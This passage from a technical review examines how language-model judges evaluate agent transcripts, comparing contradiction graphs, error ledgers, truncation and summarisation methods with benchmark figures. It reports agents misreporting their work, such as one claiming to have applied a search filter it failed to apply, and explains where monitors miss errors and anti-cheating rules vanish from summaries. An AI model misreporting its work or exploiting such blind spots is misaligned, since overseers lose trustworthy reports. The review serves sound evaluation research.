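The program also accounts for changes to the user's request. If the user writes "change the slogan to", it temporarily leaves the old slogan out of the comparison, so that the assistant isn't wrongly penalised for using the new one. The weak judges on Plan-RewardBench made the opposite mistake of accepting work that followed the old request.

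The table compares the method with two judges built on GPT-4o. The first two columns show how well each evaluator's scores for whole dialogues match the order of human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, on a set of planted contradictions and topic shifts.

| Evaluator | Short dialogues (MT-Bench) | Longer dialogues (MultiChallenge) | F1 on planted errors |
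|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, current turn only | 0.57 | 0.49 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o, full history | 0.66 | 0.61 | 60.4% |
| SKG-Eval | 0.73 | 0.74 | 79.8% |

The result on longer dialogues is the most useful of these. When the researchers replaced the graph comparison with a model that looks for contradictions directly in the text, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.65, so the graph accounts for much of the lead over GPT-4o. Agreement fell to 0.67 when they stopped merging names across turns, which suggests that matching names matters about as much as remembering what was said. The last column is weaker evidence, because the test has only six sessions and the researchers designed them around the kinds of conflict the program looks for. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current judge might do much better with the full history.

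The method would probably miss the kettle refund. It compares facts only if they share a subject or an object. Here, one fact is about clearance items and store credit and the other is about a kettle and a card, so connecting them requires inferring that "CL" means clearance. The researchers acknowledge that the program may miss contradictions that depend on implicit knowledge, and that its results depend on the triples. If the small model leaves a line of the policy out of the graph, later comparisons can't recover it.

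*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of record, for agents that search the web and write up an answer. In its method, DRIFT, a language model reads the whole run and makes a ledger of the agent's claims. For each claim, the ledger lists where the agent introduced it, where it first affected the work, which later parts rely on it, and whether the agent was still exploring it or had committed to it. A second stage looks for support for the important claims and labels that support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. A third stage traces which unsupported claims affected the answer.

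The ledger helps separate errors from ordinary exploration. An agent can reasonably search for a person's name to see whether it fits, but it makes an error if it treats the name as the answer without checking it. On 1,000 annotated runs, DRIFT located errors more accurately than other ways of auditing a run, with a maximum gain of 30 percentage points. Each run was divided into only about 12 segments.

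The graph builder works forwards, so at step 3 it has to select which lines of a policy to store before the kettle has come up. DRIFT can start from the refund and search backwards for what supports it, which leads to the policy. But the model that makes the ledger reads the whole transcript first, so it can miss distant evidence just as an ordinary judge can.

### Recent errors and errors spread over rounds

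*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) compares recent errors with errors that have had time to spread. A model is given a partly finished task in which an agent has been running several tools in parallel, and it must work out what went wrong and revise the plan. At the first of two difficulty levels, the error is in the previous round. At the second, errors carry over from earlier rounds or accumulate across several. The benchmark has 10,626 such cases.

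The table shows diagnosis scores out of 100. They reflect whether the model correctly refers to the earlier plan and tool results, finds the root cause and recognises which later work it affects.

| Model | Error in the preceding round | Errors spread over rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 72.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 62.1 |
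| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.2 | 40.4 |

The two older OpenAI models lost more than five points on the harder level, while the newer models in the table lost at most 2.5. This is encouraging, but unlike judging, the test indicated that something might need repair, so the models could look for it. The harder level also changes both the distance and the number of errors. The additional errors could make the root cause harder to find, or give the model more chances to detect that something is wrong.

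Guan and colleagues also report scores by type of error for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Both models did worst at diagnosing redundant tool calls at both levels. At the easier level, DeepSeek scored 69.3 on redundant calls and 83.1 on arguments of the wrong type. A wrong type is visible in the call itself, whereas a redundant call can be valid and is a mistake only because of another call. For these two models, whether an error depended on other steps affected scores more than whether it was in the latest round.

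### An experiment that changes only the distance

None of these results isolates the effect of distance. Many published figures also measure the distance from the error to the end of the run or the visible failure, rather than to the evidence against the error. For example, Wang, Wen and colleagues report that in LongRCA Bench, root causes lie a median of 48 steps before the end, and the best method names the exact step in 13.2% of runs. A judge may easily catch an error 48 steps from the end if the evidence against it is in the step just before the error.

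Wang, Wen and colleagues propose a more direct test, a dependency-delay experiment, which varies the number of steps between when an agent sees a fact and when it needs it. They say the tasks should otherwise match, with random assignment and clean controls. They designed the experiment for agents and did not run it, and none of the other studies discussed here has run it on judges.

It should be easier to run on judges. A longer delay may change what an agent does, but a judge can grade recorded transcripts in which the agent always makes the same mistake. For the kettle refund, researchers could leave out the supervisor's note and prepare two versions:

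| Step | Rule nearby | Rule far away |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Returns policy | Returns policy |
| 4 | Page about delivery times | Returns policy again |
| 58 | Kettle's order details | Kettle's order details |
| 59 | Returns policy again | Page about delivery times |
| 60 | Refund to the card | Refund to the card |

If the two pages are equally long, the versions have the same length, the same number of copies of the rule and the same error in the same place. The nearest copy of the rule is one step away in the first and 56 steps away in the second. Each version also needs a clean parent, in which the agent gives store credit. With paired discrimination Δ,

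cost of distance = Δ(nearby) − Δ(far away).

Moving the rule closer to the error also moves it to a later part of the transcript, where the judge might use information more reliably. To check this, the researchers could repeat the test with the refund at steps 90 and 120, and move the nearby copy of the rule with it. If judges do equally well on the nearby version each time, the rule's place in the transcript is unlikely to explain a lower score on the distant version.

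Wang, Wen and colleagues also suggest combining different delays with different ways of summarising the history, to see whether condensing it makes long delays more harmful. With judges, researchers could follow each wrong pass by asking what the policy allows for clearance items. If the judge answers correctly, it can find the rule when told to look for it, and the developer could have it look up the relevant rule before grading each refund.

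## What is lost when a transcript is cut to fit?

A developer who cannot fit a whole transcript into the judge's context window, or does not want to pay for every token of it, has to decide what to leave out. Yu and colleagues found that 17% of the failed runs in Who&When exceed 32,000 tokens, about the limit of some open models. The simplest solution is to delete text by a fixed rule. The remaining text keeps its original wording, so a bad paraphrase can't mislead the judge. But the deleted part may contain the error or the evidence that reveals it, and no judge can detect an error that doesn't change the text the judge sees.

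### Simple cuts and the errors they hide

In the kettle example, the returns policy is at step 3, the kettle's price code at step 18, the supervisor's note at step 41 and the wrong refund at step 60. Suppose the run ends at step 62 and the judge has room for only 20 steps, or for shortened versions of all 62.

| Cut | What the judge gets | Why it may miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | Steps 1–20 | The refund is missing |
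| Keep the end | Steps 43–62 | The rule and the price code are missing |
| Keep both ends | Steps 1–10 and 53–62 | Nothing marks the kettle as a clearance item |
| Cap each tool output | Every step, with long outputs shortened | The line about clearance items may come after the cap |
| Drop repeated text | Every step, with only the first copy of each passage | The evidence survives, but may be further from the error |
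| Keep only the final reply | One message | The rule and the price code are missing |

Truncation commonly keeps the end of a transcript. The truncation method in *BudgetBench* (2026), which compares memory strategies for agents, keeps the system prompt and as many of the newest messages as fit. This method needs no extra model calls, but it can lose decisive older evidence. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) scores steps with an input limit of 8,192 tokens. It drops the oldest steps first but always keeps the task description and the step it is scoring.

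Keeping the task description when cutting a transcript is a simple precaution. In TrajErrBench, about half of the critical errors in customer service conflicted with the agent's instructions, and a judge can still check those if the instructions are kept. Nearly all the others conflicted with an earlier step, which this kind of cut may remove.

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, shortens a run by discarding the middle and dividing the available space equally between the start and the end. A judge that sees only the start and end can compare the request with the outcome, which may be enough to decide whether the run failed. This method is less suitable for finding the cause of a failure, because critical errors in TrajErrBench tend to come in the middle or later part of a run.

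A judge that grades one part of a run at a time can work from the steps around that part. *TRIAGE* (2026) gives its judge the task and up to five steps on either side. The later steps help the judge recognise an exploratory action that turned out to be useful, but the judge can't see a rule that the agent read ten steps earlier.

Exact copies of text add no new facts, but deleting them can leave the only remaining copy far from the step where it matters. If the agent had reread the returns policy just before the refund, deleting the second copy would leave the judge with only the one at step 3, 57 steps away from the error. A program that deletes whole repeated steps, and not just their text, can also hide a refund that the agent issued twice.

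Keeping only the final reply loses the most. Mohammadi's reply-only judge could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. For agents that operate phones, *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) found that a judge given only the last screenshot did worse than one given evidence from every step, because the last screen doesn't show how the agent got there.

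### Cuts that make correct actions look wrong

Missing text can also cause false alarms. For example, if a cut removed the supervisor's note, a correct refund for a damaged kettle would look wrong.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) traces real cases of transcripts being cut to fit. In some test runs, a model had to approve each change to a shop's or airline's database before the agent made it. The model received only the first 800 characters of each of the 20 most recent messages. If the result was still longer than 6,000 characters, it received only the last eight messages. In the shop runs, 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters.

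In the runs that Im examined, these limits removed the order's status or the proof that the customer had verified their identity, so the checking model rejected valid requests. Both facts are short, but one was deep in a long tool result and the other came from early in the conversation. Developers who use such limits could store facts like these separately and attach them to every check.

### How LiteTrajEval chooses what to keep

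Phan and colleagues designed a more selective cut. Their method, LiteTrajEval, shortens a run to at most 50,000 characters and sends it to the judge in a single call. The shortening uses no language model, but it relies on rules that a model writes beforehand for each kind of agent:

1. A program collects tool responses and other outputs from past runs and standardises details that change every time, such as timestamps and request numbers.
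2. It groups outputs that are nearly identical. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that two outputs share divided by the number of different tokens in the two together. A typical threshold is 0.7.
3. A language model reads examples from these groups and writes rules. Each rule has a text pattern and marks any output that matches it as a warning or an error.

An output that matches no rule gets the status "ok". The program marks each step of a new run this way, then shortens the outputs. It first converts structured data to a more compact notation, then replaces text repeated from an earlier step with a short reference to that step. It keeps the agent's own actions and the order of the steps.

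If the run is still too long, the program sets a minimum allowance for each output:

*m*ᵢ = min(*ℓ*ᵢ, *M*), with *M*(ok) < *M*(warning) < *M*(error),

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the length of output *i* after the earlier steps and *M* depends on its status. The program then shares out the remaining space by what Phan and colleagues call waterfall reduction. It starts with the "ok" outputs and shortens the longest one until it is as long as the next longest. It then shortens those two together, and so on, until the run fits or every "ok" output is down to its minimum. Only then does it touch the warnings, and after them the errors. If even the minimums don't fit, it simply cuts off the excess.

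### The allocation on five steps

The table below works through an invented example with a budget of 8,000 characters for the outputs. The minimum allowances are 500 characters for "ok", 1,500 for warnings and 3,000 for errors.

| Output | Status | Full length | Minimum | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Returns policy | ok | 9,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 500 | 500 |
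| 2. Customer's orders | ok | 4,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 3. Stock search, incomplete | warning | 3,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 4. Failed e-mail, with technical details | error | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 5. Refund accepted | ok | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | | 21,300 | | 16,300 | 9,300 | 8,000 |

In round 1, the program cuts the returns policy to the length of the order list. In round 2, it cuts both to their minimum length. The run is still 1,300 characters too long, so the program cuts those characters from the warning and leaves the error message whole.

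Suppose the refund in step 5 breaks a rule in the returns policy and the failed e-mail is irrelevant. The judge then gets the full e-mail error but only about 6% of the policy. An agent that reads a policy correctly and later ignores it produces no error message. Policies are also among the first texts to be shortened, because they are long.

The program does not pick those 500 characters at random. It splits the output into passages and selects them one at a time by maximal marginal relevance, a method from document search. Each time, it takes the passage *u* with the highest value of

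λ · sim(*u*, *a*) − (1 − λ) · max sim(*u*, *v*).

Here *a* is the task plus the step's own input, and *v* is any passage already selected. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises repetition. The next table uses invented similarities and assumes there is room for two passages.

| Passage in the returns policy | Similarity to *a* | Similarity to the first choice | Score, λ = 0.7 | Score, λ = 0.9 |
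|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds go to the original card | 0.8 | – | first choice | first choice |
| Refunds to a card take five days | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 | **0.54** |
| Clearance items get store credit only | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.26** | 0.42 |

With λ at 0.7, the program selects the clearance rule as its second passage because the other candidate mostly repeats the first, but with λ at 0.9 it leaves the rule out. In both cases, it compares the policy with the task and the call that fetched it, not with later steps. Like the graph builder in *SKG-Eval*, it has to select lines of the policy without any information about the clearance kettle that comes up later.

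### How strong are the results?

Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding the step from which a failed run never recovers. AgentRx has a model write constraints for the run, checks the steps against them and passes the violations to a judge. This takes several model calls, and LiteTrajEval costs much less.

The table shows how often each method flagged at least one step as faulty. For the runs where it did, the table also shows how many of the failures people had marked were within one step of a flagged step.

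| Method | Magentic-One: runs with a step named | Magentic-One: failures matched | τ-retail: runs with a step named | τ-retail: failures matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx, GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 40.2% | 86.2% | 51.8% |
| LiteTrajEval, GPT-5-mini | 97.7% | 66.2% | 89.6% | 78.6% |
| LiteTrajEval, Gemini 3 Flash | 95.4% | 71.1% | 86.2% | 77.8% |
| LiteTrajEval's status rules, no judge | 56.8% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 36.3% |

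The paper gives the count behind AgentRx's 40.2% as 21 of 77, which is 27%, so 21 is probably a misprint for 31.

With the same model, LiteTrajEval leads by 26 points on the Magentic-One runs and 27 on the τ-retail runs. But all 73 runs had failed, so the test could not measure false alarms. A judge that flags everything would score 100% in the first and third columns.

The measure of matched failures also favours methods that name more steps, because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses. Naming every third step would match every failure. LiteTrajEval can name several steps (it named three in the garden-hose run), while AgentRx is designed to name one. The 43 Magentic-One runs in which AgentRx named a step contain 77 marked failures. With one step per run, it could match only about 56% of them, unless two failures were close together. LiteTrajEval's 66.2% is higher than that, so part of its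 lead probably comes from the number of steps it may name.

Phan and colleagues did not test the same judge on the uncut runs or vary the budget, so their results can't show whether the cut improved accuracy, reduced it or made no difference. The τ-retail runs average 35,870 characters, well below the budget of 50,000, so most of them needed no waterfall reduction. The lead over AgentRx was just as large there as on the Magentic-One runs, which average 82,607 characters. This suggests that how the program allocates the budget contributes little to the lead.

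Barke and colleagues report the closest result to an uncut baseline. On 44 Magentic-One runs, a single call to GPT-5 with the whole run identified the exact critical step 32.6% of the time, compared with about 36% for the best versions of AgentRx. With the older model o3, the single call scored 34.1% and AgentRx 33.3%. A single call on the full text was about as good as AgentRx on these runs, so a method that outperforms AgentRx may not outperform that call. These figures aren't directly comparable with LiteTrajEval's because the models differ and these count only exact matches.

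### Error messages are a poor guide to causes

The last row of the table shows how much the status rules miss. On their own, they flagged at least one step in 25 of the 44 Magentic-One runs and 9 of the 29 τ-retail runs. They flagged a step within one step of 21 of the 78 marked failures on Magentic-One (27%) and 4 of the 31 on τ-retail (13%). These totals include failures in runs where the rules flagged nothing.

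A cut that kept only steps with error messages and the steps right next to them would therefore remove most of the failures that people marked, because many errors produce no message. In the garden-hose run, for example, the agent cancelled the whole order and the tool accepted the call. The cut would also keep many messages about problems that the agent soon fixed.

LiteTrajEval reduces this risk by keeping every action and at least part of every output. The judge could still read the call that cancelled the order. But when an action is wrong only because of something in an earlier response that looked normal, the waterfall shortens that evidence before it shortens any error messages. A developer could test a different order, such as one that protects policies and the customer's records as well as errors.

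### The same judge with different cuts

To measure what is lost in a cut, researchers have to keep the judge fixed and change only how much of the transcript it gets. Im did this with 120 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench. In the main experiment, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, got at most 600 characters of each tool result, and the program cut the middle out of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. Im then repeated the test with the full text.

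The verdict changed in only 8 of the 120 runs, five times from fail to pass and three times from pass to fail. For comparison, when the judge got the same input twice, its verdict changed in about 2% of cases. Agreement with human labels of whether the agent handled the task correctly rose from 58.4% to 60.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The verdict changed in five runs for a version of the judge that also had the company's policy.

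This result is weak evidence that cutting is harmless, because GPT-4.1-mini had little accuracy to lose. In 53 of the runs, people had found that the agent wrongly changed the database or wrongly left it unchanged. The judge marked 8 of these as failures with the shortened text and 6 with the full text. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, marked 34 of the 53 as failures with the full text, but Im did not run it on the shortened version. The transcripts were also short, at most 26,195 characters.

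In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined a program that turned recorded runs into text for judges. A bug made the program leave out every tool call, and 53 of the 60 steps that the judges had to grade were blank. The program's own checks had still passed. The files also matched their recorded checksums, but a match shows only that a file hasn't changed since the program wrote it.

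The researchers restored the calls and tested the same judges again. From each run, they took one step that people had labelled wrong and one earlier step labelled correct. For each step, the judges got the run up to that step, and a flag counted only if the judge gave it twice. The table shows the number of flags out of 30.

| Judge | Calls missing: wrong steps | Calls missing: correct steps | Calls restored: wrong steps | Calls restored: correct steps |
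|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 15 | 19 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 23 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 17 | 19 | 7 |

Without the calls, none of the judges could separate wrong steps from correct ones well. Opus 5 gave no verdict on blank steps, but the other four often flagged them, including many that were correct. Three judges flagged fewer wrong steps when they could read the calls, so recall alone would suggest that they judged better without them. But the number of wrong steps flagged minus the number of correct steps flagged rose for every judge, from between −1 and 7 without the calls to between 10 and 18 with them.

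Xia and colleagues also tested the judges with the rest of the run included. With the calls restored and the text ending at the step being judged, the five judges together flagged 99 of 150 wrong steps and 34 of 150 correct ones. With the full run, they flagged 92 wrong steps and 17 correct ones. Without the later steps, the judges thus raised twice as many false alarms and caught only seven more wrong steps. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since the annotators had also read the full runs.

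### When cutting helps

Cutting distracting or misleading text can improve a judge's accuracy. In Ghafouri's study of clinical agents, judges detected misreported values better without the agent's reasoning. Adding the record system's responses to the tool calls raised paired discrimination on those values by 0.64. A developer who has to remove one kind of text from similar runs should therefore start with the agent's reasoning. But the reasoning often takes up less space than the tool outputs, so removing it may not shorten the transcript enough.

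Adding irrelevant text can also worsen a judge's performance. When Yu and colleagues put similar failed runs into a judge's prompt as examples, it did worse than with no examples. They attribute this to the logs being long and containing little useful text. The study of phone agents reports that removing raw trajectory context raised its judge's precision, the share of positive verdicts that are correct, to 0.882.

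Which text the judge gets may matter more than how much. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what judges received on seven public datasets and found that this mattered more than the choice of judge. Judges needed much less than all the available material, but it had to be the right material. A judge that got only a reference did no better than one that got only the output (balanced accuracy of 0.552 against 0.565, where guessing gives 0.5).

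Much of the bulk in agent runs is easy to identify. At Huawei, most of what LiteTrajEval removed came from the few very long outputs. If a log query produces 5,000 routine lines and one unusual one, a cut that keeps the unusual line loses almost nothing. Cutting the same share of a returns policy is riskier, because any line may matter later.

A developer can estimate whether a cut is worthwhile from planted errors. Let *q* be the share of errors for which the shortened transcript still contains both the error and the evidence against it. Let Δ(kept) be the judge's paired discrimination on those errors with the shortened text, and Δ(full) its discrimination on all errors with the full text. If the judge gets nothing from the other errors,

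Δ(cut) = *q* · Δ(kept),

so cutting helps only if

*q* > Δ(full) ÷ Δ(kept).

Suppose a judge scores 0.50 on full transcripts and 0.70 on shortened ones that still contain the evidence. Cutting then raises the score only if it preserves the evidence for more than 71% of the errors. If the judge scores 0.65 on full transcripts, that threshold rises to 93%.

Measuring *q* requires no calls to a judge. For each planted error, the researchers know which passages a judge would need, such as the refund, the clearance rule and the kettle's price code, so a short program can check whether all of them remain after the cut.

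## What is lost when a transcript is summarised before judging?

In summarise-then-judge, one model condenses the transcript and a judge reads only the condensed version. A summary can cover every step in much less space, but it replaces the original text with a model's description of it, whereas a cut keeps some of the original text. The judge may then miss an error because the summary omits the evidence, as a cut can, or misstates it.

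### Who writes the summary, and in what form?

The pipeline has four steps:

1. The developer picks a summariser. It can be the same model as the judge, a cheaper model, or the agent itself, since many agents already summarise their own history when their context window fills up. Developers of agents call this compaction.
2. The developer writes its instructions, which set the length, list what to keep, and may allow or forbid comments on how well the agent did.
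3. The summariser reads the transcript, either all at once or one step at a time, and writes the summary.
4. The judge reads the summary, preferably with the original task beside it, and gives its verdict.

The table shows four kinds of summary of the kettle run, in which the agent refunds a clearance item to the customer's card even though the policy allows only store credit. The wording is invented.

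| Form | What the judge might read | Can it find the error? |
|---|---|---|
| One free summary | "The agent resolved several order problems and refunded a kettle the customer disliked." | No, the rule and the price code are missing |
| A summary of each step | Step 3: "Opened the returns policy." Step 18: "Found the order: kettle, $35." Step 60: "Refunded $35 to the card." | No, for the same reason |
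| A fixed form with fields | Rules read: "Clearance items get store credit." Refunds: "$35 for a kettle, to the card." | Only if a field also asks for price codes |
| Several levels of detail | Step 60 in full, steps 58 and 59 shortened, one line for each earlier step | Only if the lines for steps 3 and 18 keep the rule and the code |

A summariser that reads the whole run has the refund at step 60 in its input when it selects what to keep from the policy at step 3. But it has to process a long transcript carefully, which is the difficulty the pipeline was supposed to avoid. Summarising one step at a time makes each input easy to process, but the summariser then has to select details without information about which ones will matter later.

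The choice of summariser can matter too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), larger models continued their work from summaries written by a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On a test of replicating research papers, this made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. These models were agents, not judges, but the results are a reason to test a cheaper summariser with the intended judge before relying on it.

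### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose an error shows only if the judge knows one particular fact. Let *s* be the probability that the fact survives in the summary and *c* the probability that the judge catches the error when it does. If the judge never catches the error without the fact,

recall = *s* × *c*.

With *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8, recall is 0.72. If the judge needs two facts, and each survives independently with probability 0.9, recall is 0.9² × 0.8, or about 0.65. To catch the kettle refund, the judge needs three facts (the rule, the price code and the refund), so recall is about 0.58. To notice that eleven refunds of $10 exceed a $100 limit, the judge needs all eleven amounts, and recall falls to about 0.25.

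The summary may lose facts together, for instance when it skips a whole step, or keep one at the expense of another. With two facts, this makes little difference to recall, which is 0.72 if the summary always loses both or neither and 0.64 if it never loses both. With eleven facts, recall could be anywhere from 0 to 0.72.

A more serious problem is that *s* and *c* may both depend on the type of error. Suppose half the errors are obvious, so that their evidence always survives and the judge always catches them. For the other half, *s* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.6. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.8, and multiplying them gives an estimated recall of 0.72, close to the true overall figure of 0.74. But recall on the subtle errors, which most need a judge, is only 0.48.

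Researchers can estimate *s* before they run the judge. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) defines a summary's completeness as the share of key facts that at least one of its sentences supports, with a model deciding what counts as support. To adapt this to judging, researchers would list the facts needed to detect each planted error, because a general list of key facts might leave out the price code.

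### What summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues provide the best available figures on which facts summaries keep. They extracted 269 user-set constraints from 44 real sessions between users and coding agents, then checked whether the agent's next summary of its own history kept each one. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall, but the rate varied by type of constraint.

| Type of constraint | Lost in the next summary | Recall if the judge catches 80% of the rest |
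|---|---|---|
| Feature requirements: what to build | 6.2% | 75% |
| Process instructions: how to work | 35.9% | 51% |
| Scope exclusions: what not to touch | 36.8% | 51% |

The last column is a calculation, since Salle and colleagues did not test judges. Language models also extracted the constraints and decided which had survived, and the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19% with a judge from another model family. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone grading an agent's conduct from such summaries, because the rules an agent is most likely to break unnoticed, such as a ban on changing certain files, are among those most often missing.

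The researchers also tracked three anti-cheating rules through long runs in which agents rebuilt a program from scratch. The instructions for the summaries included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, yet the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules out of three, and the tenth omitted 1.93. If each rule had the same independent chance of surviving every new summary, the tenth would have omitted about 2.9, so the losses weren't independent. Much of the gap between 1.93 and 2.9 probably comes from differences between the models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never omitted all three.

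These summaries were meant to help an agent continue its work, and a summariser writing for a judge could have better instructions. A developer can also give the judge the original task in full, but that wouldn't preserve a rule the agent learned along the way, such as the one about clearance items.

A summary that works well for the agent may not be good enough for a judge. For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens, summarising earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores, even though rules kept disappearing. The rules existed only in the conversation, but the agents could recover what they needed for the task by rereading their files, which a judge that gets only the summary cannot do.

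Summaries suit some questions better than others. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), an agent built on GPT-5 that summarised its input scored 70.5 on a web-research test but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line. Deciding whether a customer got a refund is like the research test, because a few lines settle it, but checking a 120-step run for any error is closer to OOLONG-Pairs.

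*KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, so even a much better judge cannot recover a lost detail from it. If the kettle's order had an ordinary price code, the card refund would be correct, but the summary could still be "Found the order: kettle, $35." The judge's paired discrimination on this error would be zero, as it was for Mohammadi's reply-only judge.

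### What summaries get wrong

Agents describe their own work in their reasoning and messages, and a summariser may repeat that description as fact. Lù and colleagues found that judges sometimes did the same when reading the agent's reasoning directly. In one run, a web agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second item in the first row but wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

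A summary can make this problem worse by removing the signs that the claim came from the agent. A judge has less reason to check the claim if the summary says "The agent applied the filter" instead of "The agent wrote that it had applied the filter". *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in coding agents, similarly notes that a summary restates things in another voice, which can change what seems settled and what seems important. A developer can reduce the risk by telling the summariser to attribute every claim and to record the tool's output separately.

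Summaries also hide small errors. In the lamp run, the agent opened a return for item 882 when the customer wanted to return item 881. The summary "Opened a return for the lamp" describes that step fairly but omits the item number, so a judge reading only the summary can't detect the error.

Finally, a summariser can add false statements. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a 2026 competition in which a model split each summary into individual claims and compared them with the source. For the leading systems, between 0.10% and 0.55% of claims contradicted the source. Even these low rates matter for long runs, whose summaries contain many claims. If a summary made three claims about each of 120 steps and the mistakes were independent, it would contain at least one contradiction 30% of the time at the lower rate and 86% of the time at the higher one. Agent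 logs could be easier or harder to summarise than medical conversations, and most false claims would concern steps that don't affect the verdict.

Errors in a summary can lead the judge to a wrong verdict. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that picks the best of several attempts at a computer task from written accounts of each one. Across 159 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, the judge's choice disagreed with the benchmark's official check on 35. Human inspection confirmed that the judge was wrong on 12 of those, and eight of the 12 mistakes came from false statements in the accounts. In one case, the model that wrote the account had missed the minus sign in front of a number.

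The other four were failed attempts in which the agent overwrote correct work that a helper program had already done. These attempts involved many clicks, so their accounts were long and detailed, and the judge preferred them to the short accounts of attempts in which the program had done everything in one step. A summary can therefore mislead a judge by how much detail it contains, even if every statement in it is true.

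### Describing a run without grading it

If a summariser decides that the agent succeeded, it may choose details that fit, and the judge will then read evidence selected to support a verdict. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, try to prevent this. A model turns each coding run into a process summary with four fields:

- the goal of the task
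- the context the agent explored
- the edits it made
- an overview of the path it took.

The instructions tell the model to describe only observable actions and edits, and not to infer whether they were correct or what the agent was thinking.

Duan and colleagues use their summaries to estimate an agent's score on a full benchmark from a small sample of tasks. The summaries improved those estimates, but nobody has tested whether they help a judge. They would also need to change before a judge could use them, because the summariser receives the benchmark's own solution as well as the agent's. The benchmark's solution helps the summariser identify the relevant files, but could also lead it to emphasise the places where the agent's edits differ, which would indirectly reveal the correct answer.

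A summary isn't neutral just because the summariser is forbidden to give a verdict. The summariser still has to guess what matters when deciding, for example, to include a line about the returns policy and leave out the page about delivery times.

### How judges do with summaries and with other views

Lù and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of web agents includes NNetNav, a judge that reads summaries. A model describes how the page changed at each step, and the judge rates the run from 1 to 5 from those descriptions, with 4 or 5 counting as a pass. The researchers' own judges are simpler and read the agent's reasoning, its actions and the text of the final page. Precision is the share of passed runs that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed.

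| Judge | What it reads | Precision | Recall | Failed runs passed for every 100 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | Summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 75 |
| Simple judge, Llama 3.3 | Reasoning, actions and final page | 67.7% | 79.0% | 38 |
| Simple judge, GPT-4o | Reasoning, actions and final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 36 |

When both judges used the same model, the NNetNav judge, which read summaries, passed about twice as many failed runs as the other. Its precision was lower on all five sets of tasks in the benchmark. A likely reason is that the final page often shows whether the agent reached its goal, while a list of changes mainly shows that the agent was active. But the judges also differed in their prompts and in how they gave a verdict, and a stricter pass mark might have raised NNetNav's precision. The models are from 2024, so the exact figures are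 weak evidence about current judges.

The same benchmark has a cleaner comparison between two versions of another judge, both using GPT-4o. Both versions read the agent's thoughts and actions, but one also received the final screenshot and the other a written caption of it. Precision was 67.6% with the screenshot and 67.7% with the caption, and recall was almost the same too. Describing a single screen in words therefore lost little overall, but on tasks that require visual reasoning, precision fell from 61.2% with the screenshot to 56.0% with the caption.

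Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared several kinds of summary. An agent built on GPT-5 Mini attempted each of 361 computer tasks ten times, and a judge chose one attempt per task. A single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time.

| What the judge compares | Success rate of the chosen attempts |
|---|---|
| A summary of the whole run in three to six sentences | 55.0% |
| Five screenshots from each run | 56.0% |
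| A caption for every screenshot | 56.8% |
| An account of what each action changed | 60.2% |

The top three differ by only six or seven tasks, which could easily be chance. The accounts in the last row beat the short summary by about 19 tasks. A model writes these accounts by comparing screenshots from before and after each action, with a marker where the agent clicked and an enlarged view of that area after the action. This lets it notice, for example, that clicking a Save button had no effect, which a caption of either screenshot alone could easily miss.

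Writing these accounts cost an average of $0.11 per task, compared with $0.03 for the judge to compare ten attempts. The judge did better with the accounts than with screenshots, but it got only five screenshots from each run because more would not have fit, so the result doesn't show that summaries are better than the complete record.

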